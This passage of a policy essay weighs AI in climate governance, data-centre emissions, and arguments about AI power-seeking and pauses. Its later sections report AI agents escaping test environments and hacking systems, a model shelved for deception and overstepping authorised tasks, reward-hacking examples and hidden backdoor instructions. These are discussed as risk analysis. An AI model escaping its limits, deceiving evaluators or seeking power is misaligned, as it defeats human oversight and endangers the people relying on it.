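### Cheap expertise and central authority

AI may instead spread expertise that only rich states could afford before. The evidence on cost supports this, since AI forecasts and learned climate models are cheap to run. A small island state could use such tools to test a rich country's claims about its flood risk. Citizens can ask questions about IPCC reports through chatbots such as ChatClimate.

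Machen and Pearce reply that being able to query climate science is different from taking part in decisions about it. That seems right, and the four questions show the limits of the benefit. Cheap expertise helps a poor state check the Coastal Fund's ranking, but doesn't give it a say over the objective, earlier access to the results or an extra vote. The benefit can also go to someone else. Machen and Pearce cite work on forest monitoring, where digital tools helped Indigenous communities document their ties to the land but also exposed them to new surveillance. Access that depends on a foreign company can also end overnight, as it did in June.

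The other argument is that some global risks are too urgent for 30 ministers to handle, let alone 190 governments. The table of 40 governments supports this, since one careless country is enough to cause some of these dangers. A central authority can also act fast. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the president's order, while the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 ended without agreement on a proposed pact.

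Speed is valuable when a decision can't wait, such as whether to stop the release of a dangerous model or a virus. It is a poor reason to bypass voters on a carbon price, which has to last for decades and needs their consent to survive a change of government. A central AI system wouldn't remove the free-rider problem either, because somebody would still have to make countries comply.

Machen and Pearce compare the routine use of AI in the name of a climate emergency with a traditional state of emergency. A traditional state of emergency is formally temporary and has a leader whom people can name and hold responsible. When AI is used routinely, responsibility is spread across developers, data suppliers and officials, and the arrangement has no end date. A government that wants emergency powers over AI or the climate should have to accept a time limit and name a leader who can be held responsible.

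### Remedies

**Open models and data.** The Coastal Fund's members could check the ranking much better if they could download the model and its data, and nobody could withdraw a copy they already held. Publishing everything about a flood model carries little danger. Releasing a general model with strong hacking abilities is more dangerous, because its developer can't recall it. The fund could insist on open software for the projections and the ranking, and use a closed model only for tasks it can do without, such as drafting letters. Open software doesn't help members who have no staff able to run it, so the fund would have to pay for that staff.

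**Several suppliers.** Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Counting the suppliers is not enough, though. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. Suppose the fund has three fallbacks:

| Fallback | What it depends on |
|---|---|
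| A second company's model | Company B, cloud provider X |
| An open model on the fund's own computers | Weather agency W |
| Human analysts | Files stored with cloud provider X |

X and W together can stop all three. If the open model also ran on X's computers, X could stop them alone. The test is to find the smallest group whose refusal would leave the fund with nothing, and the aim is to make that group larger. Contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect against the failure of one company but not against a decision by the US government.

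**Public audit.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. An auditor of the Coastal Fund should be able to rerun past rankings with other objectives and publish the results, so that the board has to choose openly between the port and the delta. A citizens' assembly could help pick the objectives. Auditors would have more trouble with the second route to a coup, an instruction hidden in a model, because whoever hides it will try to make it pass the audit. The American case also shows that a right to information can fail when an administration withholds the documents. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* would give legislators a role before the government deploys a major AI system. It compares such systems with senior officials, whom the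 US Senate has to confirm, because one system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

**Rights of appeal.** Appeals have the best chance when people can see that a machine has harmed them. In 2020, British students protested against exam grades that a predictive model had helped to set, and forced the government to reverse its decision. People in a delta village left off the fund's list may not know that they have anything to appeal against, so the fund should have to notify the places it rejects and give its reasons. Sahoo warns that appeals that almost never succeed can make things worse, because they make the system look accountable and encourage more delegation. If 200 places appeal in a year and only two win, the ranking may be excellent, or the appeals panel may be following it blindly. The fund can find out which by giving the panel some rankings that the fund knows are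 wrong, as in the tests of human reviewers.

**Expiry dates.** The fund's permission to use the model could end after three years unless the board votes to renew it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set similar limits on the government's power to restrict AI models, making it temporary and subject to disclosure, judicial review and possible congressional override. An expiry date works only if the fund could manage without the model. Otherwise the board will renew the permission every time, which is the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

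The fund can keep that option by having its own analysts rank a tenth of the projects each year without the model. Forty analysts at $150,000 each would cost $6 million, or 0.06% of its spending. Their budget should be separate from the money for emergencies, as Sahoo proposes for prevention work in general, so that it isn't spent on the next big flood. The fund should also record how long the analysts stay and how often anyone challenges a ranking. If both numbers keep falling, it should cut back its use of the model while it still has people who can rank projects without it.

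## Counting the emissions and the dangers that AI adds

An AI system has side effects even when it is under control. The computers use electricity, which produces emissions, and the most capable systems may be dangerous in themselves. A government has to weigh both harms against whatever the tools improve. The emissions are easier to count than the danger.

### How much data centres emit

Data centres, which run websites, video and office software as well as AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's newer World Energy Outlook projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for that year.

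An increase from 485 to 1,000 is 515 terawatt-hours, or 515 million megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour causes 0.45 tonnes of CO2, the extra emissions are

515 million × 0.45 ≈ 230 million tonnes a year

The answer depends heavily on the power supply. The table repeats the calculation with figures from the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), on the assumption that all the extra electricity comes from one kind of grid.

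| Grid | Tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour | Extra emissions, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| World average, 2025 | 0.435 | 224 |
| World average, 2030 | 0.360 | 185 |
| European Union, 2030 | 0.090 | 46 |
| China, 2030 | 0.415 | 214 |
| India, 2030 | 0.585 | 301 |
| Southeast Asia, 2030 | 0.615 | 317 |

Cleaner grids also reduce the emissions of existing data centres. At the world average for emissions per unit of electricity, emissions from all data centres would rise from 211 million tonnes in 2025 (485 × 0.435) to 360 million in 2030 (1,000 × 0.36). This 71% rise is close to the 70% that Kitson reports from the IEA. The 2030 total would be about 1% of the roughly 35 billion tonnes of CO2 that the world emits each year by burning fuel.

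Data centres' sources of electricity differ between regions, which an average can hide. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewable sources around 70% in the European Union. A contract for wind power may not keep emissions down. If a data centre buys the output of a wind farm that would have supplied a city, and the city uses electricity from gas instead, total emissions still go up.

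Efficiency gains make the forecast harder. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also using AI for video and long agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres still grew by 50% in 2025.

### What a ministry's own tools add

The tools for climate decisions account for a tiny part of this. At the 2025 world average, training the learned climate model ACE2-SOM and running it for the 5,000 simulated years in the flood example would cause about 0.6 tonnes of CO2, including the emissions from producing its training data. Simulating the same 5,000 years with the physics-based model SHiELD, which uses a finer grid, would cause about 18 tonnes.

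AI forecasts use more energy, but still very little. If a simple query takes 0.3 watt-hours and a researched forecast takes a thousand times as much, an office that updates its forecasts on 300 questions every day for a year would use about 33,000 kilowatt-hours and cause about 14 tonnes of emissions. Even if the emissions were ten times higher, they would be less than a millionth of those from all data centres.

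So a ministry would save almost no energy by giving up its climate models and forecasters. The hundreds of millions of tonnes of emissions matter instead for deciding how fast AI as a whole should grow and what should power it.

### What AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that it could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, in three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. They put the extra emissions from data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. (These figures convert other greenhouse gases into the equivalent amount of CO2.)

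| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get more out of solar and wind power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Help people share journeys and switch to electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate how fast people would adopt a technology, the team scored it on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. They weighted the scores, partly using expert opinion, and used the spread of earlier technologies to convert the result into a market share. Then they judged how far AI would raise the scores by 2035. This judgement largely determines the savings from food. Substitutes would have 8% to 14% of the meat and dairy market without AI's help and 18% to 33% with it, or 27% to 50% in the most ambitious case. If AI made no difference to what people eat, the total saving would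 fall to about 2.3 billion tonnes.

The electricity figure also looks too high, because it is based on AI raising the output of existing solar and wind capacity by up to 20%. Better forecasts and grid management mostly recover power that would otherwise be wasted, so a wind farm that already delivers 90% of what it could generate can increase its output by at most 11%.

Stern's team was more cautious in estimating the emissions that AI adds, assuming that grids get no cleaner after 2022 and that data centres keep growing at the same rate until 2035. The IEA projects that all data centres will emit about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035, below even the low end of Stern's range. The team therefore compared an optimistic estimate of the emissions AI saves with a pessimistic estimate of those it adds. Outsiders can't easily check the savings because the data are not public.

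The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates smaller savings. Existing uses of AI could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as putting this at around 5% of energy-related emissions, well above what data centres emit but far short of the cuts needed to address climate change. However, the IEA sees no momentum that would ensure such wide adoption, and says the actual effect could be marginal.

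### Rebound, growth and oil

Neither saving is safe from rebound, which happens when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If AI route planning cuts fuel use per kilometre by 10% and people then drive 5% further, fuel use falls by only 5.5%. If self-driving cars tempt people off buses and total driving grows by 15%, fuel use rises by 3.5%. A rough account of the whole is

net saving = potential saving × share achieved × (1 − rebound) − data-centre emissions

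The IEA's figures are 1,400 million tonnes for the emissions AI could save and 350 million tonnes for the emissions it adds. With no rebound, AI breaks even if the world achieves a quarter of the potential saving. If the world achieves 40% and rebound cancels 30% of that, the net saving is only 42 million tonnes. If it achieves 20%, with the same rebound, AI adds a net 154 million tonnes.

Economic growth due to AI could affect emissions as much as data centres do. The IEA estimates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3%. If emissions rose in proportion, the extra growth would add roughly 300 to 1,100 million tonnes. That is probably too high, because most of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where growth takes less energy. People would also be richer, a benefit that an emissions account leaves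 out.

Stern and colleagues also leave out AI's effect on activities with high emissions, such as looking for oil and gas. A barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2 when burned. If AI helped companies find and produce an extra million barrels a day, burning them would release about 157 million tonnes a year. If 60% of this oil replaced oil from other fields, the net addition would still be 63 million tonnes. These production figures are invented, but they show that a modest success in exploration could cancel a noticeable part of the savings. AI can also help cut emissions by detecting methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

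Published research doesn't settle whether AI does the environment more good than harm. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 environmental studies and found that 82% described AI's effects as positive. Only 11% of the studies looked at wider effects such as rebound, and 53% of those described the effects as positive. It isn't surprising that most results are favourable, because researchers often study tools designed to help the environment.

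The emissions are therefore fairly predictable. The savings could be larger, but they depend on policy. A carbon price would help with both, because it would charge data centres for burning gas and reward companies that use AI to burn less. It would also discourage drivers from spending their fuel savings on longer journeys.

### Why a capable system might seek power

AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. People might use it to do harm, or a system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out a well-known version of the second worry in six steps, all of which would have to hold by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents them roughly like this:

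1. Developers become able to build very capable AI agents at an acceptable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building agents with the right aims is much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to use.
4. Some of the agents with wrong aims seek power over people.
5. They gain so much of it that humanity loses power completely.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

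The probability of a chain like this is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance, the whole chain has a 26% chance. At 60% per step, the chance falls to about 5%.

The second step seems well supported, since the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and the IEA expects another 75% increase in 2026. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps.

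An AI system can learn the wrong aims in training in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A program may also learn an aim that works in training but fails elsewhere. One that had practised opening chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Such faults are hard to find in large systems, and a system with bad aims might have a reason to hide them.

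These failures are harmless, but the argument becomes alarming once it includes instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease, make money or collect keys can achieve more if it has more computers, and it can't continue if somebody switches it off.

Thorstad replies that power being useful does not show that an agent will seek it whatever the consequences. Most people would find more money useful, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. The training failures mostly come from very simple programs. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible,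 and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues rests on counting options. Suppose an agent can end up in ten states, one of which is being switched off, and its preferences are random. Being switched off comes first in only a tenth of the possible rankings, so most such agents have a reason to avoid it.

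Thorstad objects that training does not assign preferences at random. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference, and listing a hundred more ways to harm her doesn't make that person more dangerous. Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the number of available states predicted behaviour, most agents would now go there. So either developers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

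This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. An agent can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else during a long task. The danger could also come from only a few agents with terrible aims. If developers released 1,000 different systems and each had an independent 0.1% chance of seeking catastrophic power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. That system would still have to overcome the people and other AI systems that opposed it.

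### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters' December 2026 account of a Bloomberg report. These recent incidents give some reason to doubt Thorstad's expectation that bad generalisation would become rarer as systems grew more capable and were trained on more varied material. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies.

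These incidents show that capable agents don't reliably stay within the limits their developers set. They are much weaker evidence for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a task has gained power that helps with the task, but it has not shown that it seeks lasting control over people.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. It is partly reassuring that the tests found a problem and the company shelved the release because of it. But the case is also a warning that even one of the most experienced developers can train a leading model and get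 behaviour it did not want. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company removed the problem or only the signs that its tests can detect.

People can misuse an AI even if it has no strange aims of its own. The usual example is someone with little training who gets an AI to explain how to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

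The trial is better evidence than a written quiz, because laboratory work takes manual skill that a chatbot can't supply. But a trial of this size can miss a real effect. If it had two equal groups and about a tenth of each completed the tasks, a difference of up to about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a newer one. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's risk thresholds, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

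Evidence of this kind is still rare. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues of research up to the end of 2024, 86% of the studies on existential risk were conceptual. It seems reasonable to treat unintended behaviour by AI agents as an established problem that could grow into a catastrophe, though nobody can yet measure how likely that is.

As with emissions, the danger comes mainly from the most capable general systems. A learned climate model produces weather maps and can't plan to do anything else. A forecasting system built on a leading language model slightly increases demand for such models, and it adds more risk if a ministry lets it run programs or send messages unsupervised. The ministry can avoid most of this added risk by giving the system read-only access to its sources.

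### Building the protection first

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that AI is the greatest driver of existential risk today, and argue that people should speed up the development of AI tools that protect against that risk. Some of these tools, such as forecasters and fact-checkers, help people see a danger coming. Others help rivals reach agreements. A third group addresses particular dangers, for example by automating research on AI safety, protecting AI models from theft, or screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can build a pandemic virus.

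The argument depends on timing. Suppose AI makes it easy to design a dangerous virus in month 24, but a good screening system won't be ready until month 27. Finishing the system four months sooner would have it ready in month 23, a month before the danger arises.

To do this, they suggest that developers of a screening system could collect the training data early, write tests that measure progress, and build the surrounding software before the underlying models are good enough, so that the tool works as soon as a better model appears. AI companies could reserve computing power for it, and governments could remove obstacles to its use, such as a lack of privacy protection. One advantage is that a single group can start on its own, while delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement.

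Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that the time gained may be only weeks or months where companies already have good commercial reasons to build a tool. If the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after it, speeding it up by three months would move it from after the danger to before it in 3 of 48 cases, or about 6%. Speeding it up by twelve months would do so in 25%. A 6% chance of avoiding a period without protection is valuable if the tool is cheap, but it leaves most of the risk in place.

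The calculation also assumes that the work does not make the danger arrive sooner. That is plausible for DNA screening, since a list of dangerous sequences and a contract with suppliers do little to make AI more capable (though the list itself needs protecting). Forecasting can be improved to some extent without making AI more capable, because the specialised software around a model also improves its forecasts. The assumption is hardest to defend for automated safety research, because a system that can run experiments on making AI safer can probably also run experiments on making it more powerful. If the protection and the danger both arrive four months sooner, there is no net benefit. Tools that find security flaws pose a similar problem, because attackers can use them too.

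Developing protective tools first may not be enough either. An attacker needs only one supplier that will send the dangerous DNA, so if 95% of suppliers screen orders, a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't. Protective tools also help only once organisations use them, which can take years. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. A tool that is ready in month 23 but not in general use until month 40 is late. Work on adoption may therefore deserve more money than work on the models, which companies are already improving very quickly.

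### The case for a pause

A pause instead delays the danger, giving protection time to catch up. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The same month, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

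On the same assumptions as before, if the danger is delayed by 12 months, the protection arrives first in 25% more cases, and if it is delayed by 24 months, in 50% more. Few projects to speed up a tool could achieve as much. A pause also helps with dangers that nobody has thought of and so nobody can build a specific tool for. It also gives courts, regulators and ordinary users time to adjust.

But these figures are for an ideal pause that stops dangerous work everywhere and lets protective work continue. If the screening system needs a better general model, pausing work on such models also delays the screening system. If developers abroad are eight months behind, a pause in the United States alone gains at most eight months, and less if the foreign developers hire the people it puts out of work. The supply of chips would also keep growing, so progress could jump when the pause ended. Countries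 face the free-rider problem again, because each would prefer the others to stop.

Checking compliance may be easier than it is for many treaties because large AI data centres are hard to hide. The IEA already tracks their construction by satellite, and by 2027 a single rack of their computers could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Satellites can't show whether the computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would still need access.

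The cost matters too. Suppose a pause costs the world $1 trillion in delayed benefits and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output. It pays if that chance is above

$1 trillion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 2%

The median AI expert in the persuasion tournament, who put the risk at 3%, would support this pause, but the median superforecaster, who put it at 0.38%, would not. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 10% and both would reject it. Counting future generations would greatly lower the threshold, but it would do the same for every other measure against extinction.

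Thorstad thinks policies on this scale need a correspondingly strong argument, and that doubts about AI catastrophe strengthen the case for working on poverty, health and climate change instead. That objection applies fully to an open-ended ban but much less to DNA screening, which would be worth having against human attackers even if no AI ever sought power.

A government could also combine the two approaches by making a pause conditional. It might let developers train a more capable model only after every DNA supplier screens its orders and outside testers have failed to get the previous model to break out of its test environment. Developers would then have a commercial reason to help build these protections.
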